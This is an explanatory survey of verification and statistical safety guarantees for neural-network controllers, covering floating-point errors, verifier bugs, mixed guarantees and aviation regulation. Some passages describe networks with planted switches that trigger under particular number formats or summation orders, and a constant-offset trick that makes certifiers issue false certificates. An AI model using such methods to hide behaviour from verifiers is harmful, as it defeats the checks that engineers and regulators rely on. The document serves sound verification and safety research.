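A deployed network can behave differently from the verified one even if their weights are identical, because most verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds after every operation. Jia and Rinard (2020) demonstrated this in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. They started with images for which the verifier MIPVerify had proved the network robust, meaning that no small change to the image could alter the network's answer. They darkened each image until the verifier could only just prove this, found the permitted change that came closest to altering the answer, and then added tiny random changes to look for a case where rounding altered it. They tried 64 images on each of five standard ways of running the network. In 82 of the 320 cases, including some from each of the five, they found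 a permitted change that altered the answer even though the verifier had ruled this out.

The researchers deliberately chose images at the edge of what the verifier could prove, so the 82 cases do not mean that a quarter of proofs are wrong. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked at ordinary test images instead. The certifier in that study uses exact arithmetic to compute how strongly the network can react to a change in its input. In three normally trained networks, a search found no false certificates for ordinary images at the usual size of change. False certificates appeared only for specially constructed images and changes of about a millionth or less.

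Murray then added a constant of a million or more to every neuron in one layer of each network and subtracted its effect in the next. In exact arithmetic this makes almost no difference, but in practice rounding the large numbers loses the small digits that carry the answer. The modified digit-reading network was still 98.33 percent accurate, and the certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 images, but at least 24 of these certificates were false. The same change produced at least 204 false certificates in a network for clothing images and at least 370 in one for photographs of objects and animals.

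Szász and colleagues ran ten verifier configurations, including versions of β-CROWN, on networks with planted switches. All ten missed the switch that depends on the number format and the best-hidden switch that depends on the order of additions. Several of these tools account for rounding, but only in their own calculations, so they correctly bound the output of the ideal network but miss how the deployed network departs from it.

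As a remedy, Jia and Rinard suggest restricting the network to coarse, evenly spaced values so that the verifier and the deployed network get exactly the same results. Murray's certifier instead computes a limit on the rounding error and requires that much extra margin. It takes milliseconds per image and loses few certificates, except for the network trained on photographs, where additional measurements before deployment recover most of the loss. It covers only a single use of a network, not the physical system.

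Another option is to verify the program code that runs on the chip. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested eight general software verifiers on 912 such problems. The best verifier gave 375 correct answers but also raised 69 false alarms. Another, PeSCo, misclassified unsafe code as safe in 10 to 27 cases, depending on the settings. Checking the code avoids the mismatch between the ideal and the deployed network, but these tools aren't yet reliable.

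If nobody has tampered with a controller, rounding error is probably a smaller concern than hardware error. Rounding typically changes a command by around one part in a million, while a throttle or brake can easily be off by several percent. A proof with a reasonable margin will usually hold despite rounding, but only an explicit bound on the rounding error makes this certain.

### Wrong verdicts from verifiers

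A verifier is a program and can have bugs. In the 2023 VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for tools that check networks without the physical system, Marabou reported verifying every case in one set of problems. The organisers later found this result unsound. Such errors are hard to notice because when one tool reports a proof for a hard problem and no other tool finds a failure, nobody knows the right answer.

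Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) created *SoundnessBench*, a set of problems with known answers, to test verification tools. They trained 26 networks to give wrong answers at chosen points and right answers nearby, which produced 206 failures that the usual searches would not find. On two of the networks, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each declared all ten cases with hidden failures safe in one configuration. Both tools relied on a software library that assumed two settings of a certain type of layer were always equal, and it gave wrong bounds without warning when they were not. The developers have since fixed the error. The 2023 version of Marabou wrongly verified 29 of 30 cases on three other networks. The 2024 version and the fourth tool, PyRAT, gave no false proofs.

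α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT shared the bug, so agreement between them would have been poor evidence here. The organisers added these problems to the competition in 2025, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) notes that any proof of safety on them probably indicates a bug.

In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) list incorrect results for eight of the 13 tools:

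| Tool | Incorrect results | Instances solved |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 254 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 2,637 |
| nnenum | 58 | 1,378 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 1,551 |
| ACT | 10 | 1,558 |
| SobolBox | 2 | 559 |
| CORA | 1 | 1,776 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 |

Agate is an early, unfinished tool. The count includes both false proofs and cases where a tool reported a failure but did not supply a valid example. It leaves out any false proof that no other tool refuted. Vibecheck, whose developers had AI write the code, came second overall with no incorrect results.

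The scoring deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one, so a tool that guesses will usually lose. Rounding complicates the scoring. Earlier competitions accepted failures that broke the rules by a tiny amount, so two tools could both count as correct when one proved a property and the other refuted it. In 2026 the organisers required the input to satisfy the rules exactly. They eventually want each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check, which would make a bug in the verifier matter much less.

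### Tests on real hardware compared with proofs over a model

Running the real system has a major advantage over a proof because nobody has to list what might go wrong. A run on a real car includes the effects of its throttle, sensor delays, tyres and rounding errors, even if nobody thought to model them.

For example, testing in the number format that triggers the first switch planted by Szász and colleagues would have exposed the switch almost immediately, because the network gets 99.89 percent of images wrong in that format.

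A random test can miss rare effects. An effect that occurs in one run out of 10,000 has only a 4.5 percent chance of appearing in 459 runs. The accuracy of Murray's modified digit-reading network fell by only 0.07 percentage points, a drop that a random test might miss, yet someone who searched for nearby images could make the network fail.

Hardware tests also tend to avoid the conditions that matter most. Few teams will repeatedly make an emergency stop in front of an experimental car at motorway speed, so they test at lower speeds or with soft targets, and the test distribution no longer matches the one in use. They also usually test one or two vehicles and apply the result to thousands. If each car's brakes differ slightly, 459 runs with one car sample the distribution of brakes only once.

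A worst-case proof finds rare failures that its model includes, but neither it nor percentile verification is likely to find a rare effect that the model leaves out.

### Monitoring the assumptions in use

Engineers can watch for broken assumptions after release:

| Assumption | Check during use | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Use matches the test distribution | Compare recorded conditions and costs with those from the test | Rare conditions that have occurred only a few times or never |
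| Runs are independent | Compare costs between days, places and vehicles | A shared cause that has not yet appeared |
| The model contains the real physics | Compare each measured state with the states the model allows | Errors in states the system has not visited |
| The covered set contains the real conditions | Compare measured conditions with the set before and during each run | Conditions that no sensor measures |
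| The verified network is the one that runs | Check the file's digital fingerprint and replay recorded inputs | Differences that those inputs do not trigger |

For a percentile, counting runs that exceed the certified bound is better than waiting for failures. In the invented 459-run test, the bound was −1.8 m, so at most 1 percent of runs should leave less than 1.8 m beyond the safe gap. If the guarantee still holds, the chance of seeing 19 or more such runs in 1,000 is below 1 percent. If a shift has raised the rate to 3 percent, the count will reach 19 about 99 percent of the time, so the engineers may learn of the shift before a crash. If they check the count every day, they need a test that allows for repeated checks, such as the betting method.

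A single clear violation of its assumptions is enough to make a worst-case guarantee inapplicable to a run. This happens, for example, if the car's acceleration differs from the model's prediction by more than the proof allows. The car can then switch to a simpler backup controller if it detects the violation early enough for the backup to work.

The check can also look ahead. Lindemann and colleagues describe online verification, which checks whether every possible continuation of a partly completed run meets the requirement. The result is often inconclusive, because at least one possible continuation nearly always violates the requirement. Predictive versions forecast the likely future states and give earlier, more definite warnings. But these forecasts usually rely on recorded runs, so a shift in conditions can make the monitor wrong at the same time as the guarantee it checks.

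## Guarantees that are worst-case in some variables and statistical in others

A run of a cruise controller depends on several uncertain quantities, such as the starting positions, the lead car's braking, the grip of the road and the light reaching the camera. An engineer can cover every value of some quantities and sample others to support a claim about a fraction of their possible values.

Sampling suits a quantity whose distribution engineers can record, such as the gap at which the car begins to follow another. Covering every value suits a quantity that an opponent could choose or whose distribution nobody knows. Each covered quantity makes a proof harder, but sampling more quantities does not require more test runs. The probabilistic tube of Liu and colleagues already combined the two approaches, covering every starting state but limiting the noise only with a stated probability.

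### Why the order of the claims matters

Suppose that a cruise controller can meet 100 equally likely starts and 100 equally likely road surfaces, which makes 10,000 combinations. Controller A fails from each start on exactly one surface, a different one for each start. Controller B fails from one particular start on all 100 surfaces and never fails from the other 99. Both fail in 100 of the 10,000 combinations, but they satisfy different claims:

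| Claim | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| At least 99% of all combinations are safe | true | true |
| From every start, at least 99% of surfaces are safe | true | false |
| From at least 99% of starts, every surface is safe | false | true |

With x for the starting state and w for the environment, the last two claims are

for every x: Pr over w [J(x, w) ≤ c] ≥ p

Pr over x [J(x, w) ≤ c for every w] ≥ p

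Both give an overall success rate of at least p if the start and the surface are independent, but they protect against different changes. A driver who always sets off from the same place is still safe on 99 percent of surfaces with controller A, but with controller B might have the one bad start and fail every time. If an icy winter made ice much more common, A would fail far more often from the start at which it fails on ice, while B's failure rate from each start would stay the same. Someone who can choose the surface after seeing the start can always defeat A, but can defeat B only from the bad start.

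### Sampling the starts and covering every image

Mixed guarantees suit controllers that rely on cameras, because engineers usually have good equations for how a car moves but not for how a street looks from every position in every kind of light. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, sample the starting states and cover every image that a model of the camera can produce. Controller B satisfies a guarantee of this form.

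The camera model is a conditional generative adversarial network, a neural network trained to produce realistic images for a given input. It takes the state s, such as the car's distance from the lane centre and its heading, and ten numbers z between −1 and 1, which stand for whatever else affects the image, such as lighting and road texture. The method relies on one assumption, that for every state and every real environment, some z makes the network produce an image within a distance ε of the real one.

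The verification then goes as follows:

1. Draw a starting state at random from the operating distribution.
2. Enclose all the images that the generator can produce for that state, with z anywhere in its range, and widen the result by ε.
3. Bound the controller's action over all these images, and use the equations of motion to compute a set that contains every possible next state.
4. Repeat from the whole of that set until K steps are complete, and check that every state along the way is safe.
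5. Do the same for the other sampled starts, and count how many the verifier could prove safe.

Steps 2 to 4 are ordinary reachability analysis with the camera included. If the computed set contains the car's true state at one step, then by assumption the computed images include the true image, so the next set contains the true next state. This holds even if the environment changes from step to step. The verifier does not need the probability of any lighting condition, because it covers every condition the generator can represent.

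The last step turns the count into a guarantee. If the verifier proves V of N sampled starts safe, then with confidence 1 − δ the share of all starts from which the car is safe in every environment is at least

V/N − √(ln(2/δ) / 2N)

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an observed share is likely to lie from the true one. A start that the verifier could not settle counts as a failure, so a weak verifier lowers the guaranteed share but does not make it wrong.

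### A tighter bound from the same starts

With 10,000 starts, all verified, and δ = 0.01, the subtracted term is 0.0163 and the guaranteed share is 98.4 percent, which permits failures from one start in 61. The exact one-sided binomial bound on the same data is 0.01^(1/10,000), or 99.95 percent, which permits failures from one start in about 2,200.

| Starts sampled | Starts verified | Hoeffding bound | Exact binomial bound |
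|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 96.4% | 99.77% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 98.4% | 99.95% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 93.4% | 94.5% |

Hoeffding's inequality is loose here because it allows for the largest variation a count can have, which occurs when about half of the starts succeed. Counts vary much less when nearly all succeed. The formula also covers errors in both directions, although only an overestimate of safety matters. Guaranteeing 99.9 percent when every start passes takes about 2.65 million starts with Hoeffding's inequality, compared with 4,603 with the binomial bound. Since each start requires a full reachability analysis, the binomial bound is the better choice.

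### Results for taxiing and lane following

Ma and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. The first is aircraft taxiing, although they call it aircraft landing in the paper's summary. The controller steers the nose wheel in the flight simulator X-Plane 11, and the aircraft starts up to 10 m to either side of the centre line. The second task is lane following in the driving simulator CARLA, and the third is lane following with a real one-tenth-scale car in a miniature city. They trained the generators for the two simulators on 20,000 labelled images each, then adapted the CARLA generator to the miniature city with 400 images they labelled by hand.

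They also trained the controllers to be easier to verify. Each controller started as a copy of a conventional one. Training penalised wide bounds on its distance from the lane centre, concentrated on the hardest starts and gradually lengthened the horizon K. With 2,000 sampled starts per task and α,β-CROWN as the verifier, these controllers had considerably higher guaranteed shares than three controllers trained with earlier safety methods. In 100 ordinary simulated runs of 200 steps, they drove about as well as the others.

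The images were greyscale and only 8 by 16 pixels. The verifier can handle images this small, but a distant pedestrian would hardly show up in them. Ma and colleagues list the low resolution and the small number of values in z among the limitations.

Even with the guarantee, the car may fail from the share of starts that the bound leaves out, after step K, or in conditions that the generator cannot reproduce, such as glare from a wet road if the training images contained none. Ma and colleagues give no measured value of ε, and test images can support the assumption only statistically. If 459 fresh images all lie within ε of something the generator can produce, then with 99 percent confidence at least 99 percent of images do. But a 50-step run uses 50 images, so as many as half of all runs could still include an image outside the assumption. The part of the guarantee that covers every environment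 would then depend on a rather weak percentile.

*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) replaces the camera with a model that has no z and produces one image per state. This leaves the verifier fewer quantities to cover, but the model can no longer represent changes in lighting at the same position. When the bounds are too loose, the method chooses which part of the state to split based on its effect on the controller's action. The test problems were braking in CARLA and three standard control tasks, including CartPole.

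### Neural reachable tubes

Sampling can also check a function that a neural network has learned but nobody has proved correct. The grid-based method in the rover example computes the lowest future safety margin for every state, but it becomes impractical beyond about five dimensions. DeepReach trains a neural network to approximate this margin. The network also supplies a controller, which always steers towards states with a higher margin. The states from which the system cannot avoid a collision form its backward reachable tube, and the states outside the tube should be safe. The network only approximates the margin, so some of the states it marks as safe are not.

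Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, bound the share of a supposedly safe set that is unsafe. They draw starting states at random from the set, simulate a complete run from each, count the failures and apply the exact binomial bound to that count. They derive this bound using both the scenario approach and conformal prediction, and prove that conformal prediction reduces to the scenario approach.

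The main example has three cars that must avoid each other, each with two coordinates and a heading, so the state has nine dimensions. Of 3,684,118 sampled states, 731 led to a collision. By the usual formula, 3,684,118 is the smallest number of samples that can certify a failure share of at most one in 100,000, with an error rate of one in 10¹⁶, if no run fails. With 731 failures and the same error rate, the bound on the failure share is about 26 in 100,000.

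An earlier version of the method accepted only sets with no failing samples, so the engineer had to shrink the set until it excluded every known failure. Lin and Bansal tolerated some failures, which enlarged the certified set from 0.56 to 0.81 of the state space but lowered the guaranteed safe share from 99.999 to 99.974 percent. Because the error rate is very small, an engineer can also compare 1,000 candidate sets, all fixed in advance, and pick the largest one that passes, with at most a one in 10¹³ chance that its bound is false.

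The network was also retrained on the costs of simulated runs. For a rocket that had to land while avoiding no-go zones, the original network gave no set of states that was 99.99 percent safe, while the retrained network gave one that filled 19 percent of the state space.

This is a percentile guarantee over starting states, although the word "tube" suggests a worst-case result. Up to 26 in 100,000 starting states may lead to a collision, and those states may lie close together. The simulated cars had no disturbances, so each starting state led to exactly one run. With wind, one simulation per starting state would show the effect of one gust sequence, which might not be the worst. Lin and Bansal leave worst-case disturbances to future work.

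### Certificates for stochastic systems

Each test in Lin and Bansal's method is a complete run. A certificate instead imposes a condition on each state separately, so people may be tempted to check that condition at sampled states.

Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, do this for systems under continuous random noise. Their certificate is a neural network V with four properties:

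- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 at every starting state.
- V is at least B at every unsafe state.
- Everywhere else outside the goal, V falls on average as the system moves.

Since V starts at no more than 1 and falls on average, the probability that it ever reaches B is at most 1/B. The system therefore reaches the goal before any unsafe state with probability at least 1 − 1/B, which is 95 percent for B = 20. This bound holds from every starting state, which is the kind of guarantee controller A satisfies.

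Kong and colleagues offer two ways to establish the four properties. One divides the state space into cells, bounds V and its average rate of change over each cell, and trains V until the bounds rule out a violation in every cell, so the properties hold everywhere. On a test process with an adjustable number of dimensions, this took 14 seconds in two dimensions, 71 minutes in four and almost 32 hours in five. They also used this method to train neural controllers together with their certificates. One controller flies a simplified model of NASA's XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft from near-hover to forward flight with a guaranteed success probability of 95 percent. It took nearly 23 hours to train.

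The other way checks the properties at a million random states while adjusting only the last layer of V. In ten dimensions, this took 94 seconds and established, with an error rate of one in a billion, that the properties hold everywhere except in a region of at most 0.013 percent of the space. If they also hold in that region, the success probability is at least 99.9994 percent. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that without this assumption, the method gives no success probability.

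### Why a small unchecked region matters

An unchecked region that fills 0.013 percent of the state space may matter for a certificate, although a failure share of that size might be negligible in a test of complete runs. One run passes through many states, and the controller determines which ones. In ten dimensions, a box that spans 41 percent of every range fills only 0.013 percent of the volume. If the unchecked region is such a box in the middle of the state space, a controller that steers towards the middle takes every run through it. States sampled evenly from the whole space give little information about the states where runs spend their time.

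Nath, Yin and Chou (2025), in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, tested a learned safety filter on a simulated wheeled robot. The filter, a neural barrier function, overrides actions that look unsafe. Only 46.4 percent of 1,000 runs stayed safe, which they attribute to training that enforces the barrier condition only at sampled states.

One solution is to sample the disturbances and cover all the states. *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* does this for a system with known equations. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", where "probably" refers to the confidence and "approximately" to the permitted failure rate.) The method draws M disturbances and looks for a barrier function whose condition holds at every state for every sampled disturbance. With confidence 1 − δ, a new disturbance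 then keeps the system in the certified set with probability at least 1 − ε from whatever state the run has reached. This justifies multiplying the probabilities over k steps, as in the earlier bound of (1 − ε)ᵏ.

The order of the claims matters here too. A weaker theorem in the same paper guarantees, for each state separately and with confidence 1 − δ, that the next step is safe with probability at least 1 − ε. At δ = 0.01, the certificate has up to a 1 percent chance of being wrong about any given state. A certificate computed from one batch of samples may therefore be wrong about some states, and nobody knows which. A run of 50 steps might enter one of them, so the per-step probabilities can no longer be multiplied.

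The stronger theorem also needs fewer samples. For a barrier function with ten adjustable coefficients, ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the stronger theorem needs about 29,000 sampled disturbances, while the weaker one needs about 560,000. However, the stronger theorem requires the barrier function to be linear in its coefficients, which rules out training a whole neural network as the certificate.

### Safety without a time limit

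The guarantee (1 − ε)ᵏ still shrinks towards zero as k grows. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) considers systems with a bounded safe set and independent disturbances from a known bounded range, any part of which can occur. It proves that such a system has a positive probability of staying safe forever from some starting state only if the safe set contains a robust invariant set, which is a set that no permitted disturbance can make the system leave.

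To see why, suppose that no such set exists. Then from every state in the safe set, some sequence of disturbances drives the system out. Because the safe set is closed and bounded and the motion is continuous, there are a number of steps N and a probability q > 0 such that, from any state in the safe set, the system has at least a probability q of leaving within N steps. The probability of staying safe for m periods of N steps is therefore at most (1 − q)ᵐ, which goes to zero as m grows. So even a claim that such a system has a 1 percent chance of lifetime safety requires a worst-case guarantee on some set of states.

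Wu and colleagues turn this into a two-part method. They first compute a robust invariant set with an ordinary barrier certificate that covers every disturbance. For a cruise controller, this set might contain the states where the gap is so large that even the hardest permitted braking cannot cause a violation. They then use sampled disturbances to show that the system probably reaches this set from a wider range of starting states.

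The second part uses a function h that is positive on the certified starts and has a maximum H outside the invariant set. At each step, with probability at least 1 − ε, h grows by a factor γ greater than 1. If it grows at every step, the system enters the invariant set in at most K steps, because h cannot exceed H outside that set. If h starts at 1 percent of H and γ is 1.1, K is 49. With ε = 0.001, the system reaches the invariant set within 49 steps with probability at least 0.999⁴⁹, or 95.2 percent, and is then safe forever.

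The system can still fail during those steps, under disturbances outside the assumed range, or when the equations are wrong. Independence is also a strong assumption for wind, since one strong gust often follows another. The published implementation requires polynomial equations for the whole closed loop, so an engineer would first have to approximate a neural controller with a polynomial and account for the error.

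### Different guarantees for different regions

A complete driving system is far too large for any of these proofs. In *QuantiVA*, Li, Qin and colleagues (2024) treat the system as a black box, divide the conditions it may meet into regions, and give each region its own verdict. They applied the method to Interfuser, an automated driving system, in CARLA. Up to 12 parameters describe each scenario, including eight for the weather and others such as the speed of another car. The score is the smallest distance to any other road user during the run, and it must be at least 0.2 m.

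QuantiVA trains a small neural network to predict this distance from the parameters. It then compares the predictions with sampled runs and records the largest error, λ. With a permitted share of 1 percent and an error rate of 0.001, the paper's formula requires 1,582 runs, after which at least 99 percent of scenarios have an error no larger than λ. (Since λ is simply the highest error in a sample, the exact formula would require only 688.) A verifier then checks whether the predicted distance minus λ is at least 0.2 m in every scenario in the region. The possible verdicts are:

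| Verdict | What the method found |
|---|---|
| PAC-model safe | The prediction minus λ is large enough throughout the region |
| PAC safe | No sampled run failed, but the proof for the prediction did not succeed |
| Unsafe | At least one sampled run failed |

If the proof fails, QuantiVA adds runs and retrains. If that doesn't help, it cuts the region in half along the parameter that most influences the prediction. In one emergency-braking scenario, λ was 8.21 m over the whole region, so the network would have had to predict more than 8.4 m everywhere. After QuantiVA split the region by the height of the sun, λ fell to 1.32 m in the half with the higher sun, and the proof succeeded there.

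Five of the nine scenario variants had no failing samples, and two of these were PAC-model safe throughout. The other four variants were unsafe. In one variant with a pedestrian crossing the road, the two halves contained 591 and 144 failing samples, so engineers know which half to examine first. Unusually large values of λ also led the researchers to runs in which Interfuser stopped in the middle of the road for no reason or braked repeatedly.

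Li, Qin and colleagues consider PAC-model safety much stronger than PAC safety. For the car itself, though, both guarantee that at least 99 percent of scenarios in the region are safe. The worst-case proof applies to the small network, whose predictions may be off by more than λ in up to 1 percent of scenarios. The proof adds evidence that the distance does not drop towards the limit in any part of the region the network captures.

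Dividing the space limits how far failures can concentrate, because the 1 percent applies within each certified region, not just overall. Failures may still cluster inside a region or depend on something the 12 parameters leave out. The method assumes that the parameters fully determine each run, so it does not cover other drivers who behave unpredictably. Each region and each retraining also counts as another attempt, so a careful user would divide the error rate among them.

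### A small verified controller beneath a large planner

The remaining design avoids verifying the large network. Many robots use a generative planner, a model with millions of parameters that proposes a path from an image or a written instruction. Reachability tools cannot handle such a model. When Nath and colleagues tried a planner with only three layers of 256 neurons, the computed reachable set grew without limit even though the simulated runs stayed close together.

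They therefore use the planner to propose a path and a tracking controller with two layers of eight or 16 neurons to follow it. The controller's only inputs are the differences between the current state and the next few points on the path. Once the path is fixed, a verifier can leave out the planner and compute the reachable set of the small controller and the physics over 100 steps. The set covers every start in a box and every disturbance up to a stated size. If it avoids all obstacles and ends inside the goal, the path goes into a library of verified paths.

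During use, the planner proposes a new path, and the robot follows the most similar path in the library instead. If the proposal is bad, the robot may follow a poorly chosen path, but it won't collide in the model because every path in the library has been verified.

In simulations of a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, 78.5 percent of 126 paths from one planner were safe when the quadrotor executed them directly, and 94.4 percent were safe when the tracking controller followed them. When a vision-language model, which plans from pictures and text, planned for a wheeled robot, only 16 percent of 50 trials were safe even with the tracking controller. With the libraries, every run from the verified starts is safe within the system model, partly because the method discards every path it cannot verify. Computing the reachable set for a full quadrotor with 12 state variables took 36 minutes,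 so engineers have to build the library in advance.

The same paper shows why its method does not rely on simulation. One path produced seven collisions in a million random runs, and a 459-run test would have found no collisions more than 99 percent of the time. The computed reachable set touched the obstacle, so the method would have rejected the path at once. The overlap alone would have left the verdict at "unknown", but the simulations confirmed that collisions were possible.

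This design guarantees safety in the worst case, but its guarantee that the robot's paths will resemble the planner's is statistical. If the planner has a 10 percent chance per attempt of producing a path close to the one it would propose in use, and such paths can be verified, 30 attempts give a 95 percent chance that the library contains one. This calculation assumes no disturbances. If the library is too small, the robot is less flexible but just as safe.

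The robot can still collide with something if it starts outside the verified box, if a disturbance exceeds its limit, or if the equations are wrong. In some of the experiments the equations were a neural network fitted to data, so the proof covered that network and not the robot. An obstacle that has moved is easier to handle, since the robot can check stored reachable sets against a new map in about 0.12 seconds. But that check relies on the map being accurate, and a robot that builds its map from camera images depends on an unverified network.

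## Choosing and judging a guarantee for a safety-critical controller

A controller usually needs several guarantees because its hazards differ in how much harm they do, how often they could arise and how well anyone can model them.

### A procedure for assigning guarantees

Engineers can work through a controller in six steps:

1. List the ways it could cause harm and how bad each would be. "Collision" is too broad an entry if it includes both scrapes and deaths.
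2. Estimate how many runs, hours or miles the whole fleet will complete over its life. Dividing the number of failures people would tolerate by this exposure gives the allowed failure rate.
3. Ask whether someone could choose the conditions on purpose.
4. Ask whether engineers have equations that they have checked against the real system, and whether the relevant conditions fit into a bounded set.
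5. Assign a guarantee to each hazard.
6. Write down what remains unproved and how the designers will deal with it.

The answers to steps 2, 3 and 4 largely settle step 5:

| | Trustworthy equations and a bounded set | No such equations or set |
|---|---|---|
| Tests can support the allowed rate, and nobody chooses the conditions | Percentile guarantee, or a proof if it is cheap | Percentile guarantee |
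| Tests cannot support the allowed rate, or someone can choose the conditions | Worst-case guarantee | Neither: change the design or restrict its use |

Tests can support a claimed failure rate only if there are enough runs and any mismatch between test conditions and actual use is smaller than the allowed failure rate. The second requirement is often harder to meet.

No certificate is available in the bottom right cell. Engineers can lower the speed, add an independent backup, keep the system out of certain places or put a small verified controller beneath the large network. They then have to repeat the procedure for the new design.

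### A small collision-avoidance network

The networks in the VerticalCAS benchmark advise a pilot to climb or descend based on a few numbers, such as the height difference between two aircraft and the time until they meet. The worst hazard is advice that leads to a mid-air collision. Needless advice is a milder hazard that may lead pilots to ignore the system.

As an invented example, suppose 5,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, a total of 375 million hours, and each has an encounter in which it needs the network's advice once every 10,000 hours. Civil aviation usually allows one catastrophic failure of a given kind per billion flight hours, so the network must not cause a collision in more than one out of 100,000 encounters. Even at that rate, the fleet would have a 31 percent chance of at least one such collision over its life.

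Certifying a collision rate below one in 100,000 at 99 percent confidence takes 460,515 simulated encounters without a collision, which is easy because the network is so small. But nobody knows the real mix of near-collisions to within one part in 100,000, whereas the equations for vertical motion are well known and the few inputs all have limits. A worst-case guarantee is therefore the better choice for collisions. A percentile guarantee based on recorded traffic is enough for needless advice, where the allowed rate might be one in 100.

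Engineers need to choose carefully which starting states a proof covers. At the two fastest descents in the benchmark, no network could have kept the aircraft far enough apart. Any attempt to prove safety from such states must fail, and a proof that leaves them out does not apply to an aircraft that enters one. Engineers can compute the states from which some advice would keep the aircraft far enough apart, prove that the network does so from every one of them, and use flight records to estimate how often aircraft enter the other states.

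Someone could also transmit a false altitude. The proof can allow for small errors in the reported altitude, but no network can reliably avoid an aircraft if that altitude is far off. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on system safety, *AC 25.1309-1B*, excludes sabotage from the "external events" that engineers must consider, so protecting against false signals is a separate task for security engineers.

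The verification does not prove that the pilot follows the advice in time, that no third aircraft is nearby, that the sensors stay within their error limits, or that the chip runs the network the verifier analysed.

### A camera-based driving or landing system

The second system steers and brakes a car from camera images, using a network with millions of parameters. No tool can prove the whole system safe, so the hazards need different treatment:

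| Hazard | Guarantee | Still unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting a vehicle ahead that brakes, perhaps deliberately | Worst-case, for a small braking controller that can override the network | That distance measurements stay within their error limit and the road has the assumed grip |
| Injuring a pedestrian or cyclist | Separate percentiles for night, rain, junctions and other important conditions | Conditions that nobody listed |
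| Passing a stopped school bus | Percentile from staged and simulated encounters | Unusual buses and road layouts |
| Misreading a sign that someone has altered | None | Everything, so designers rely on maps, other sensors and monitoring |

The more often a fleet encounters a situation, the stricter the percentile for it has to be. If a fleet meets 1,000 stopped school buses a day, a guarantee at τ = 0.99 allows ten violations a day. A guarantee at τ = 0.9999 allows one every ten days, but the test requires 46,050 encounters without a violation instead of 459.

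Developers can collect enough evidence about the most serious crashes only after release. Waymo estimates that human drivers in the cities where it operates have 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles. A tenth of that rate is one crash per 48 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that its cars achieve this lower rate, a developer would need them to drive 143 million miles without such a crash. That would take 3,000 cars almost a year if each drove 50,000 miles a year. Before release, the developer can offer only percentiles for staged and simulated situations, a proof for the braking controller, and an argument that these are enough.

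In an aircraft, a similar network might find the runway during landing. Under the FAA guidance, designers should assume that any single element fails during any one flight, however unlikely this is, and ensure that the failure is not catastrophic. The network therefore cannot be the only source of the runway's position, no matter how good its test results are.

A second source, such as a radio landing signal, can lower the reliability the network needs on its own. If the network is badly wrong in one landing out of 10,000, the radio signal is badly wrong in one out of 100,000, and the errors are independent, both are wrong in one landing out of a billion. When only one is wrong, the two sources disagree, and the pilot can climb away and try again. Independence is more plausible here than between two programs written for the same task, because fog that blinds a camera does not disturb a radio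 signal, but it still needs its own evidence.

### What regulators require in late 2026

#### Failure rates in civil aviation

For large aircraft, the FAA requires a catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable", which *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024) defines as not expected to occur during the total operational life of all airplanes of a type.

The International Federation of Airworthiness traces the numerical limit to a target for accidents caused by failures of aircraft systems. These failures had caused about four accidents per 10 million flight hours, and the new target was less than one. If a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, meeting the target means each can have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour.

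Engineers predict this rate by estimating how often the condition will occur over the operating life of all airplanes of the type, then dividing by their total flying hours. The rate is an average, so like a percentile, it can hide a high risk in rare circumstances. The FAA intends such numbers to supplement engineering judgement, not replace it.

The same guidance distinguishes failures from errors, which include mistakes in requirements, design and implementation. Developers deal with errors through development assurance, a planned process for finding and correcting them. A region of inputs where a trained network gives bad advice is closer to a design error than to a broken part. The FAA asks for a rate for failures and a reasoned case about errors, but does not require a mathematical proof for either.

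#### EASA's guidance on machine learning

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, asks for a reasoned case that includes statistical evidence. Its central concept is learning assurance, which extends development assurance to the training data and process. According to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, developers must test the network on independent data that reflect its operating conditions and give quantified bounds on how well it generalises to new inputs. EASA is exploring formal proof as one acceptable form of evidence.

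EASA will at first reject learned components at assurance levels A and B, the two most critical in aviation. If wrong advice from the collision-avoidance network counts as catastrophic, EASA would not approve the network under this policy, even with a complete proof.

The binding rules are unfinished. EASA's first proposal for detailed specifications, which respond to the EU's AI Act, is dated 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that a second proposal will connect those specifications to existing aviation rules, and that for now a certified system may not keep learning in service.

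Earlier guidance concentrated on supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples. That left out the many learned controllers that train by trial and error. EASA's June 2026 draft, which was open for comment until 12 August, adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate without a person present (EASA, 2026).

#### The SAE and EUROCAE standard

A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE, in the United States, and EUROCAE, in Europe, has been writing a standard called ARP6983/ED-324. Developers who follow it would document their requirements, data, training and verification, then show that the network still performs as it should once installed in the aircraft's system. The result would again be a reasoned argument based mostly on evidence about the development process.

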